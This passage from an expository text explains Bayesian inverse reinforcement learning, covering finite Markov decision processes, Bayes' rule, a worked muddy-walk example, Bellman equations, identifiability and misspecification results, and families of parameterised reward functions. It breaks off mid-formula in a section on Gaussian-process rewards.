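# Finite Markov decision processes as models for inferring rewards: components, reward parameters and priors

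## The problem of inferring values from behaviour

A finite Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states, picks one of finitely many actions, receives a numerical reward and moves, partly by chance, to a next state. People usually specify the rewards and compute how the agent should act. The model can also be used to study an agent whose rewards are unknown. An observer who knows how the world responds to each action can watch the agent and ask which rewards would explain its behaviour.

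More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour, so a probabilistic treatment suits the problem of inferring rewards. The observer writes the reward function with unknown parameters, states in advance how plausible each of their possible values is, and revises these plausibilities as the agent acts. Researchers call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns good actions from the rewards it receives. The probabilistic version is Bayesian IRL.

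### The forward and the inverse problem

Chess is a clear example of the forward problem, in which the rewards are known and the task is to find a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Programs that played against themselves for these rewards came to beat the best human players (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Given the rewards, a finite process with discounting always has at least one policy that no other policy beats from any starting state.

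Most tasks come without numerical rewards. It is hard to say what reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. But people do these things every day, and their behaviour leaves a record. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists several such records: workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments, and expert drivers in traffic. The data contain states, actions and what happened next, but not the rewards, which are what the labour economist or the car engineer wants to know.

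Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A constant reward makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Even if we rule out constant rewards as implausible, several plausible ones can remain. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process with four states in which the agent keeps returning to one of them, s1. Its usual action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The agent may be seeking s1 itself, or it may return there only because it is trying to reach s2 or s3.

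### Wants and circumstances

A woman takes the stairs although there is a lift beside them. She may like the exercise, the lift may be broken, or she may wrongly believe that it is. Her action fits all three explanations, so we cannot tell from it alone whether she took the stairs because of her preferences, her situation or her beliefs about her situation.

Even infants infer which object an agent prefers from the effort it will spend to reach it, and they infer hidden obstacles by assuming that agents move efficiently. *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark that tests machines on basic psychological reasoning, builds on these findings. In some of its videos, an agent overcomes an easy obstacle to reach an object but gives up on the same object behind a harder one. A viewer can infer something about how much the agent wants the object from this, provided the viewer can see the obstacle.

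Adults divide their explanations in a similar way. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people watched an agent choose where to eat and wrote down explanations for its choice. They were not told what the agent liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. Preferences and false beliefs both rated higher as explanations than inconsistency over time.

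The standard form of IRL avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observer fully knows how the world works and that the agent knows it too (economists call this second assumption rational expectations). Only the agent's wants then remain to be inferred. The observer has to assume either the beliefs or the wants to infer the other, and sometimes it is more credible to assume the wants. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis servers in which the researchers took the reward as given, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the players believed about their chances with each direction of serve.

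### Bayes' rule on a single choice

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of data. Write θ for the unknown quantity and D for the data. Then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior, p(θ), is the observer's probability for θ before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the data if θ is true. The posterior, p(θ | D), is the observer's probability for θ after seeing the data, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by p(D). The divisor p(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, and serves only to make the posterior probabilities add up to one.

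Suppose a guest takes the apple from a bowl that holds an apple and an orange. The host considers two hypotheses, that the guest prefers apples or that the guest prefers oranges. About three in ten of the host's friends prefer apples, so the host assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to the first hypothesis and 0.7 to the second. The host also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. In this example, the model assumes that people take the fruit they prefer 80% of the time and otherwise take the other, through haste or whim.

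| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of taking the apple | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes apples better | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Likes oranges better | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. The host now thinks it somewhat more likely than not, with probability 0.63, that the guest likes apples better. The 0.80 is the probability of the action given the hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis given the action, which would also be 0.80 here only if the host had started at even odds. If the guest takes an apple again the next evening, and each choice depends only on taste and not on the previous choice, the host can use 0.63 as the new prior and get 0.87.

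The same choice is weaker evidence of the guest's preference when the host knows less about the options. Suppose the host did not see the bowl and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the oranges had already run out, in which case anyone would have taken an apple. An apple lover now takes an apple with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and an orange lover with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The posterior probability that the guest likes apples better rises only from 0.30 to 0.39.

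### Reward, return, goal, preference and utility

In a process with many steps, an observer needs to distinguish reward from return when interpreting an agent's actions. A reward belongs to a single step. The return is the sum of rewards along a whole course of events, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is below one, so later rewards count for less. Agents in this model pursue return. Suppose γ is 0.9, and one action gives a reward of 5 now and nothing later, while another gives nothing now and 10 at the next step. The returns are 5 and 9, so the agent takes the second action, even though its immediate reward is lower. An observer who read the choice as a sign of immediate reward would wrongly infer that the second action had the higher immediate reward. Cao and colleagues see separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge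 of IRL.

A goal is a reward function that gives reward only in certain states. This is enough to model an agent that wants to reach a door, but it is too crude for a driver who wants to get home and also minds traffic, hills and ugly roads, because the driver trades these off against one another.

A preference for one option over another doesn't show how much more a person values it, but a reward function must specify the amount. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give an example in which a person wants office supplies and the reward is θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple, with θ between 0 and 1. Someone with θ = 0.6 and someone with θ = 0.9 both prefer a paperclip to a staple. If they are offered one paperclip or two staples, the first person will prefer the staples, which are worth 0.8 to them, and the second will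 prefer the paperclip, because two staples are worth only 0.2 to them.

Economists use the word "utility", but its meaning varies. Rawat and Rust use "reward" and "utility" interchangeably for the payoff of one step. Decision theorists often assign a utility to a complete outcome, in which case it corresponds to the return in a Markov decision process. Below, "reward" always means the payoff of one step.

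In this setting, an agent's values are the things given weight by the reward function that best explains its choices. This definition is a modelling choice and implies nothing about the agent's inner life. It is justified by its usefulness for prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) observe that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal or belief, one can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in new situations. They also derive bounds on what can be predicted from behavioural data alone.

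A theorem in Kang's lecture note gives a good reason to keep to that stance. Economists usually explain erratic choices by assuming that the agent always takes its best option, but that each option's appeal includes a momentary shock only the agent can see. A common approach in machine learning leaves out the shocks and gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. Kang proves that the two models give every action the same probability in every state if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, and their scale matches that of the bonus. No amount of data on states and actions could then distinguish the models, so an observer can fit the shared formula without assuming that either one describes how the agent chooses.

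### Learning a reward and learning to act

People sometimes infer rewards because they are interested in the rewards themselves, as in models of animal and human learning. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker programs that could exploit an opponent better if they knew how much the opponent cared about money or liked particular hands. Economists want to forecast how people will respond to untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data offer little guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust report that a team of economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. The team found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

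The other reason is practical. An apprentice, human or machine, watches an expert to learn to act well, and inferring the reward is a means to that end. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

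Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the usual reason for inferring rewards instead of copying the expert's actions. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless, but the reward function still applies and an apprentice can compute a new policy from it.

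That answer holds only if the apprentice has learned the right reward. Several reward functions may explain the expert's behaviour equally well but recommend different actions once the environment changes. Cao and colleagues connect this with a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made of his own field in 1976. Lucas argued that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts, so a model that merely summarises their present behaviour will mispredict their behaviour under a new policy. Almost any well-fitting reward will do for an apprentice that works under the expert's exact conditions, but an apprentice that will work elsewhere needs, as the economist does, a model that still holds when conditions change.

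Learning a person's reward is also different from adopting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot watching someone in the morning may well learn that the person wants coffee. The robot's designers want its goal to be that the person gets coffee, not that the robot does.

### A short history

The inverse question first arose in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the performance indices (scoring rules for a controller) under which a given control law would be optimal, rather than for a single right one. Kalman gave a complete answer for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses.

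Economists came to the problem separately. In 1973 Daniel McFadden published a statistical model for estimating what people care about from one-off choices among a few options. Thomas Sargent studied a version that unfolds over time in 1978, using observed demand for labour, and in 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of choices, using a Markov decision process. This work is called structural estimation because its goal is to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, not only to describe the behaviour.

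In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the machine learning problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and identified the large size of that set as the central difficulty. Their heuristic for addressing it was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

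Ramachandran and Amir (2007) inferred a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of selecting a single one. They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier method returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, one that makes most rewards likely to be close to zero. The earlier method was a heuristic that had implicitly assumed this prior.

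All this work treated the agent as pursuing its own goals while the observer only watches. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the problem as a cooperative game between a human who knows the reward parameters and a robot that does not. In this game, the human has a reason to teach the robot.

Large applications have mostly used a single best estimate of the reward, because a full posterior takes a lot of computation. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the first Bayesian method to learn from raw screen images, on two Atari video games. Earlier Bayesian methods generally needed finite worlds or only a handful of dimensions. The new method approximates the posterior, so they checked its accuracy in small grid worlds with finitely many states, where a slower sampling method can draw from the true posterior.

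## The components of a finite Markov decision process

A finite Markov decision process has six components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R, a discount factor γ and an initial-state distribution ρ0. People usually write it as a tuple (an ordered list), (S, A, T, R, γ, ρ0). Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and use costs instead of rewards. Rawat and Rust write β for the discount factor, but below β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the agent picks good actions.

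### A walk with a muddy short cut

A walker at Start wants to reach Goal. The action "short" leads through Mud to Goal. The action "long" leads around the mud through two dry cells, Path 1 and Path 2, to Goal. The walk ends after Goal. At each step the walker gets a reward for their current state: 10 at Goal, −1 in Mud and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is 0.9, so the walker has to weigh the negative reward in Mud against reaching Goal a step later.

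| Component | Type | In the mud example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Finite set | Start, Mud, Path 1, Path 2, Goal, End |
| A | Finite set | short, long |
| T | A probability T(s, a, s′) for each state s, action a and next state s′ | All 0 or 1; for instance, T(Start, short, Mud) = 1 |
| R | A real number for each state | 10 at Goal, −1 in Mud, 0 elsewhere |
| γ | A number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 | 0.9 |
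| ρ0 | A probability for each state, adding up to 1 | 1 at Start |

End is an absorbing state, which means that every action there leads back to it and earns no reward. This lets a sum of rewards over infinitely many steps describe a walk that stops. Both actions have the same effect in every state except Start, so the walker's choice matters only there.

### States, actions and transitions

A state describes the situation at one step, and it must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. This requirement is the Markov property. Once we know the current state and action, knowing the earlier ones does not change the probabilities of the next state. The mud example has this property because a walker in Mud always moves on to Goal, whatever came before. If the walker crossed the mud every day and became more likely to get stuck each time, the state would have to include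 the number of past crossings to keep the property.

We can give any process the Markov property by adding information to the state, since in the extreme case the state can hold the whole history. This makes S larger. If a state consists of d features with N possible values each, there are N^d states, so ten features with ten values each give ten billion states. Richard Bellman, who founded this branch of mathematics in the 1950s, called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Each sweep of the simplest solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

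The reward also has to depend only on the current step. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft whose goal is to shear a sheep and obtain wool. It is hard to tell from a single state or move between states whether the agent has done this, so the reward may have to depend on a longer stretch of play.

An observer may also leave out a feature that the agent can see. Suppose the walker takes the short way in dry weather and the long way after rain. If the observer's states don't include the weather, the walker seems to choose at random. Rawat and Rust explain that economists make use of this effect. The momentary shocks in economic models are parts of the state that only the agent sees, and they can make an agent that always takes its best option seem to randomise. But a missing feature causes errors in the inferred reward when the reward depends on it. If mud is worth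 −3 to the walker after rain and 0 in dry weather, an observer who ignores the weather will infer a single value that is wrong in both conditions.

The set A contains the actions available to the agent. An agent's choice is informative because of the alternatives it rejected, so an observer who is wrong about those alternatives will misread the choice. Suppose a landslide has closed the long way, and a walker who hates mud wades through it because there is no better option. An observer who still lists "long" among the actions will conclude that the walker hardly minds mud. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors of this kind for robots that learn from people's choices. Some neither help nor harm on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

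The transition probabilities T give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For a given state and action, they add up to one. In the mud example every probability is 0 or 1, but most applications involve chance. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid where an agent could try to move in four directions, and each attempt had a 30% chance of producing a random move instead. An observer who didn't know this would mistake some of the random moves for intended ones.

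Several related models change one of these components. A bandit has only one state, so the agent's actions earn rewards but never change the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only clues about the state and has to act on its beliefs about it. In a Markov game, several agents act at once, and their actions together determine the next state and everyone's rewards.

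### The discount factor and the first state

The discount factor keeps the return finite when there is no last step. If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, no return exceeds Rmax / (1 − γ), which is ten times Rmax at γ = 0.9. One can read 1 − γ as the probability the agent assigns to the process ending after each step, so the agent expects the process to last about 1 / (1 − γ) steps. Murphy notes that for a robot that acts every tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to two seconds.

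Extreme values of the discount factor γ produce odd behaviour. Murphy describes an agent in a column of three cells with an exit at each end. Only the lower exit gives a reward. With γ = 0, the agent has no reason to move down until it is next to the exit. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell is indifferent between going up and going down, because it can always turn back and collect the same reward later. With γ = 0.9, it heads straight for the lower exit.

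The initial-state distribution ρ0 gives the probability of each state at the first step. It does not affect which policy is optimal, since an optimal policy is best from every state, but it does affect what the observer sees. If the map includes a cave that no route from Start can reach, we will never learn whether the walker likes caves, however many walks we watch. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, for agents that take every action with some positive probability, even unlimited observation does not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions.

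Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent can reach every state, and remark that one may delete any state it can't reach. This is reasonable as long as the environment doesn't change. If someone later digs a path to a cave that the agent couldn't reach before, the cave's reward will matter, but the agent's earlier walks will contain no evidence about it.

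A model with ρ0 also treats the first state as random, even when the agent chose it. For example, a commuter chose the home where the morning drive begins, and that choice may reveal more about the commuter's values than the route does. An observer who attributes the starting point to ρ0 loses that evidence.

### Three ways to attach a reward

In the mud example the reward depends only on the state, so we can write it as R(s). Ramachandran and Amir use the same convention because the data in inverse reinforcement learning usually contain little information about the value of particular actions, so a reward with more freedom would probably fit accidents in the data. Cao and colleagues, like Rawat and Rust, use R(s, a), which can also express that an action is tiring or expensive in itself. The most general convention is R(s, a, s′), where the reward can also depend on the next state. With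 six states and two actions, the three conventions require 6, 12 and 72 numbers.

Because S and A are finite, the reward is a finite list of numbers under every convention, so we can treat it as a vector. With N states, a reward of the form R(s) is a vector with N entries. An observer's uncertainty about the reward is then a probability distribution over such vectors. With infinitely many states, the observer would in general need a distribution over functions.

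If the process never changes, R(s, a, s′) adds nothing to R(s, a), as Cao and colleagues remark. We can replace the reward by its average over next states,

R(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′),

and every policy keeps the same expected return from every state.

The averaging uses T, however, so the two rewards are equivalent only for those transition probabilities. Suppose a walker crosses a stream on stepping stones and falls in on one crossing in ten. A fall has a reward of −10 and a dry crossing has a reward of 0, so the average reward for crossing is −1. If the stones become slippery and the walker falls in on half of the crossings, the reward that depends on the outcome has a new average of −5. The reward that we averaged beforehand is still −1, so we would predict that the walker will cross as readily as before. That averaged reward is the same as for a walker who never minds getting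 wet but finds every crossing a nuisance with a reward of −1. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on s′ because some of their results compare several transition functions.

If we use R(s), we also have to say when the agent collects the reward. Here the walker collects it while occupying the state. If the walker collected it on entering the state, each reward after the first would arrive one step earlier, and we would divide its contribution by γ. The ranking of the two routes would stay the same, but the numbers would differ, which matters when comparing published examples.

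### Policies, values and the Bellman equations

A policy π gives action a in state s the probability π(a | s). A policy is deterministic if it picks one action with certainty in each state. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state and stays the same at every step. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π.

A return consists of the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

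V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies a similar equation, with a maximum over actions where the policy's average stood:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′).

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s, a) available there. An action is optimal if it attains this maximum.

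In the mud example we can solve the equations by working backwards from the end.

| State | Calculation | V* |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 10 + 0.9 × 0 | 10 |
| Mud | −1 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |
| Path 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Path 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |

At Start, the short way leads to Mud and the long way leads to Path 1, so

Q*(Start, short) = 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2,

Q*(Start, long) = 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

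The long way is optimal by a margin of 0.09. An agent that never makes mistakes would always take it, but a person might well take the other way now and then because the difference is so small.

Most processes contain loops, so there is no last state from which to work backwards. The usual remedy is value iteration. We guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation for V*, take the results as new guesses, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the equation has exactly one solution and any first guess will lead to it. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to a hundredth of its original size or less. At γ = 0.99 the same reduction can take 459 rounds, which is why Rawat and Rust call the method very slow when the discount factor is close to one. An observer has to solve the process again for each reward under consideration,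 so computing time matters more in inverse problems than in forward ones.

Every finite process with discounting has at least one optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. We can find one by computing Q* and picking an action with the highest value in each state. Randomising can't improve on this, because an average of several numbers is never greater than the largest of them. Changing the rule over time doesn't help either, because an agent that returns to a state faces the same prospects as on its first visit. We can therefore search only the stationary deterministic policies, of which there are |A| to the power |S|, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, that number has almost ten thousand digits. An algorithm called policy iteration avoids listing them all. It starts from any deterministic policy, computes its value, switches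 to better actions where they exist, and repeats until no improvement remains. Each round improves the policy and the number of policies is finite, so the algorithm must stop, usually within a few rounds.

Cao and colleagues stress that optimal behaviour can change suddenly when the reward changes only a little. Let m be the reward in Mud, with everything else as before. The short way has the value 0.9m + 8.1 and the long way still has 7.29, so the two are equal when m is −0.9. An optimal walker always goes round the mud if m is −0.91 but always goes through it if m is −0.89. An observer who assumes perfect optimality can therefore learn from the walker's choices only whether m is above or below −0.9. The observer also couldn't explain a walker who usually goes round but sometimes goes through, unless m were exactly −0.9.

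### For a fixed policy, value is linear in reward

Once we fix a policy, the walker's movements form a chain of states with known probabilities. Let T_π be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy:

T_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) T(s, a, s′).

Write V for the vector of values under this policy and R for the vector of rewards. The Bellman equation for all states at once is then

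V = R + γ T_π V.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γT_π) V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γT_π)^(-1) R.

Each row of T_π adds up to one and γ is below one, so the series I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + … converges to the inverse. The entry of the inverse in row s and column s′ is the expected number of steps that an agent starting in s will spend in s′, with later steps discounted. If the reward also depends on the action, the same formula holds with R(s) as the average reward of the actions that the policy takes in s.

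For a walker who starts at Start, the discounted numbers of steps in each state are as follows.

| Policy | Start | Mud | Path 1 | Path 2 | Goal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| long | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 6.561 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1 / (1 − γ). To get the value of a policy, we multiply each entry by the reward of its state and add up the products. For "short" this gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2, as before.

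None of the entries in the table depends on the reward. The value of a fixed policy is therefore a linear function of the reward, which Ramachandran and Amir write as V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R, where w(s, π) is a row of the inverse matrix. If we double every reward, we double the value of every policy. If we add two reward functions together, the values add up too. Averaging over the initial states preserves this property, so a policy's overall score is also linear in the reward. (A policy can achieve the highest possible score and still prescribe foolish actions in states that it never visits, so a top score from ρ0 is a slightly weaker condition than optimality.)

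The optimal value V* is not linear in the reward, because the best policy can change with the reward. Suppose we consider it equally likely that mud is worth −1 or +1 to the walker. The policy "short" is worth 7.2 in the first case and 9 in the second. The average is 8.1, which is also its value when mud is worth the average reward of 0. The optimal values in the two cases are 7.29 and 9, which average 8.145, but the optimal value for the average reward is only 8.1. The difference of 0.045 is the walker's average gain from learning what mud is worth before choosing a route. Ramachandran and Amir prove that someone who must choose a policy without learning this can do no better than plan with the average reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

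### Small errors in the discount factor and the transitions

With values in hand, we can see how a wrong γ or T distorts what an observer infers. Suppose the observer knows that Goal is worth 10 and that the dry cells are worth nothing, and sees a walker who never makes mistakes take the long way. For a general discount factor, the short way is worth γm + 10γ² and the long way 10γ³. The long way is better exactly when

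m < −10γ(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the observer concludes that mud is worth less than −0.9 to the walker. With γ = 0.8 the bound is −1.6, and with γ = 0.99 it is about −0.1. The same walk can therefore indicate a strong dislike of mud or hardly any, depending on how patient the observer believes the walker is. The discount factor is hard to establish independently, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

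Errors in T can have a larger effect. Suppose the mud actually holds the walker for another step half of the time. The value of Mud is then m + 0.9 × (half its own value + half of 10), or (m + 4.5) / 0.55. The walker now prefers the long way whenever m is below −0.045. An observer who believes that the mud never holds anyone still infers a reward below −0.9. This overestimates by a factor of twenty the minimum dislike needed to explain the walk, because the observer mistakes the walker's avoidance of a delay for a dislike of mud.

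Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general and more pessimistic result. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, if the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities differ even slightly from the agent's, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The result covers all the standard assumptions about how agents choose and requires only that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

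This is a worst-case result. Some reward functions lead to errors of this size, and the proof depends on allowing any reward for each transition. In the mud example, where only one number is unknown, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.91 moves the bound on m from −0.9 to about −0.82, a modest error. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards may rule out the worst cases, as long as the true reward remains in the set.

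### What the observer is assumed to know

The inverse problem starts from the same tuple without R. Terminology varies. Ramachandran and Amir use "Markov decision process" only for the tuple without a reward function, (S, A, T, γ), and call the version with one a "Markov decision problem". Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for the version without a reward and include the initial-state distribution in the tuple. Most other authors, such as Cao and colleagues, treat the reward as part of the process. Below, a Markov decision process always has a reward function, and "MDP without reward" means what the observer knows at the start.

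Skalse and Abate point out that a policy maps states to actions, so the observer could not write down what the agent did without the state set S and the action set A. The observer also has to recognise which state the agent is in at each step.

The assumption that the observer knows the transition probabilities T is stronger, though data can sometimes replace it. Cao and colleagues show that an observer who watches for long enough can estimate T by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. This works if the agent takes every action in every state repeatedly. It fails for a walker who always goes the long way, because the observer never sees where the short way leads and needs to know that to interpret the walker's choice. The observer then has to get this information from another source, such as a map.

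The discount factor γ can't be estimated by counting observed transitions, because it is a property of the agent and not of the world. Cao and colleagues assume that γ is known, along with S, A and T. The initial-state distribution is the easiest component to handle, because the observer sees where each walk begins. If chance alone determined the starting point, it carries no information about the reward.

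The remaining component is the reward function, R. It consists of six numbers in the mud example and 16,384 on Abbeel and Ng's grid. 16,384 numbers are far too many to estimate separately from a few walks, so observers usually describe the reward with fewer unknown parameters.

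## Reward functions with unknown parameters

Write θ for whatever the observer does not know about the reward, and Θ for the set of values that θ could have. Each value of θ picks out one reward function, R_θ. If we put this family in the place of R and add the observer's prior p(θ), the tuple becomes

(S, A, T, Θ, R_θ, p(θ), γ, ρ0).

For any single value of θ this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and we can compute its values and policies as before.

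The parameter θ is set before the first step and stays fixed. The agent knows its value, but the observer does not. The prior p(θ) describes the observer's uncertainty about, for example, how much a walker dislikes mud, not a random process that produced the dislike. The model excludes walkers who get used to mud, because their θ would change, and walkers who are still finding out whether they mind it, because they do not yet know their θ.

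We can also treat θ as part of the state. Each state is then a pair (s, θ), in which s changes according to T and θ stays the same. The agent sees both, but the observer sees only s. If Θ is finite, there are |S| × |Θ| pairs, so with three possible mud costs the six states of the walk become 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this construction to prove that a robot helping a person can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering everything the person did.

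Their model has one joint distribution over the first state and θ, whereas the tuple above has separate distributions, ρ0 and p(θ). A joint distribution would let the observer treat the commuter's choice of home as evidence about θ, which separate distributions don't allow.

### The mud cost as a parameter

The simplest case has one unknown number. Let the reward in Mud be −θ, where θ is zero or more, and leave everything else as before. The value of Mud is then 9 − θ, and so

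Q*(Start, short) = 0.9 × (9 − θ) = 8.1 − 0.9θ.

The long way is still worth 7.29, so the best route changes at θ = 0.9, the threshold we found earlier.

| θ | Q*(Start, short) | Q*(Start, long) | Best route | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 7.29 | short | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 7.65 | 7.29 | short | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 7.29 | either | 0 |
| 1 | 7.20 | 7.29 | long | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5.40 | 7.29 | long | 1.89 |

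The walker's best return falls steadily as θ rises to 0.9. Above 0.9, it stays at 7.29 because the walker does best by avoiding the mud, so increasing θ further doesn't reduce the return.

This small family assumes that no walker enjoys mud, since θ can't be negative. It also fixes the reward for reaching Goal at 10, which sets the unit for θ. At θ = 1, the penalty for a step in the mud is a tenth of the reward for reaching Goal.

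### Families of reward functions

Larger problems need more parameters, and the number depends on the family of reward functions. The table gives the number for each family on the 128 by 128 grid that Abbeel and Ng used, which has 16,384 states and four actions.

| Family | Content of θ | Size on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| One number per state | A reward for each state | 16,384 numbers |
| One number per state-action pair | A reward for each action in each state | 65,536 numbers |
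| Linear in features | A weight for each feature | 64 numbers, with one feature for each of 64 square regions |
| Finite list of goals | The name of a goal | One name, out of at most 16,384 |
| Gaussian process | A reward for each action in each state, correlated across similar states | 65,536 numbers, whose correlations and noise depend on 9 more |
| Programs | A piece of code | No fixed size |

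With one number per state, we can express any reward of the form R(s), but not rewards that also depend on the action or on the past. If the numbers are independent under the observer's prior, learning the reward of one muddy cell doesn't help us predict the reward of the next, and nothing we learn on this grid helps us on another.

A linear reward solves this by describing each state and action with a list of known features φ(s, a), such as the depth of the mud or the steepness of the path. The reward is their weighted sum,

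R_θ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + θ_k φ_k(s, a).

Once we know the weights, we can predict the reward of any state whose features we can measure, including states on a new map. We can also easily score a policy by multiplying the expected discounted total of each feature by its weight and adding the results, just as we multiplied the discounted number of steps in each state by its reward.

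A linear reward function must give two states with the same features the same reward, and it adds up the effects of different features. If mud is much worse for a walker carrying a child, separate weights for mud and for the child can't represent this, and we need another feature for the combination. Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, object that a linear form may be unreasonable for many practical problems, and that the results depend strongly on which features the modeller chose. Restrictions on the weights further limit whose preferences the family can represent. In the office-supplies example, the weights on paperclips and staples are θ and 1 − θ, which add up to one, so the family can't represent a person who needs neither.

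A finite list of goals is the smallest family. θ specifies one goal state, and the agent gets a reward only there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model includes this as a special case, which earlier researchers had studied as the hidden-goal process. An observer can directly calculate the probability of each goal on the list. A goal described as "the exit" carries over to a new building, but one described as "cell 4,117" does not. A list of goals cannot represent trade-offs. Suppose the observer of the muddy walk considers only the goals Goal, Mud, Path 1 and Path 2. A walker who wants only to reach Goal takes the short way, which is worth 8.1, against 7.29 for the long way. If a walker takes the long way to avoid the mud, this observer will conclude that the walker was probably heading for Path 1 or Path 2.

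Gaussian processes let similar states have similar rewards without a fixed formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A function called a kernel sets the correlation between the rewards of two states according to how far apart their features are. Qiao and Beling use a separate process for each action, with a kernel close to

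k(s, s′) = exp(−½ κ d²),

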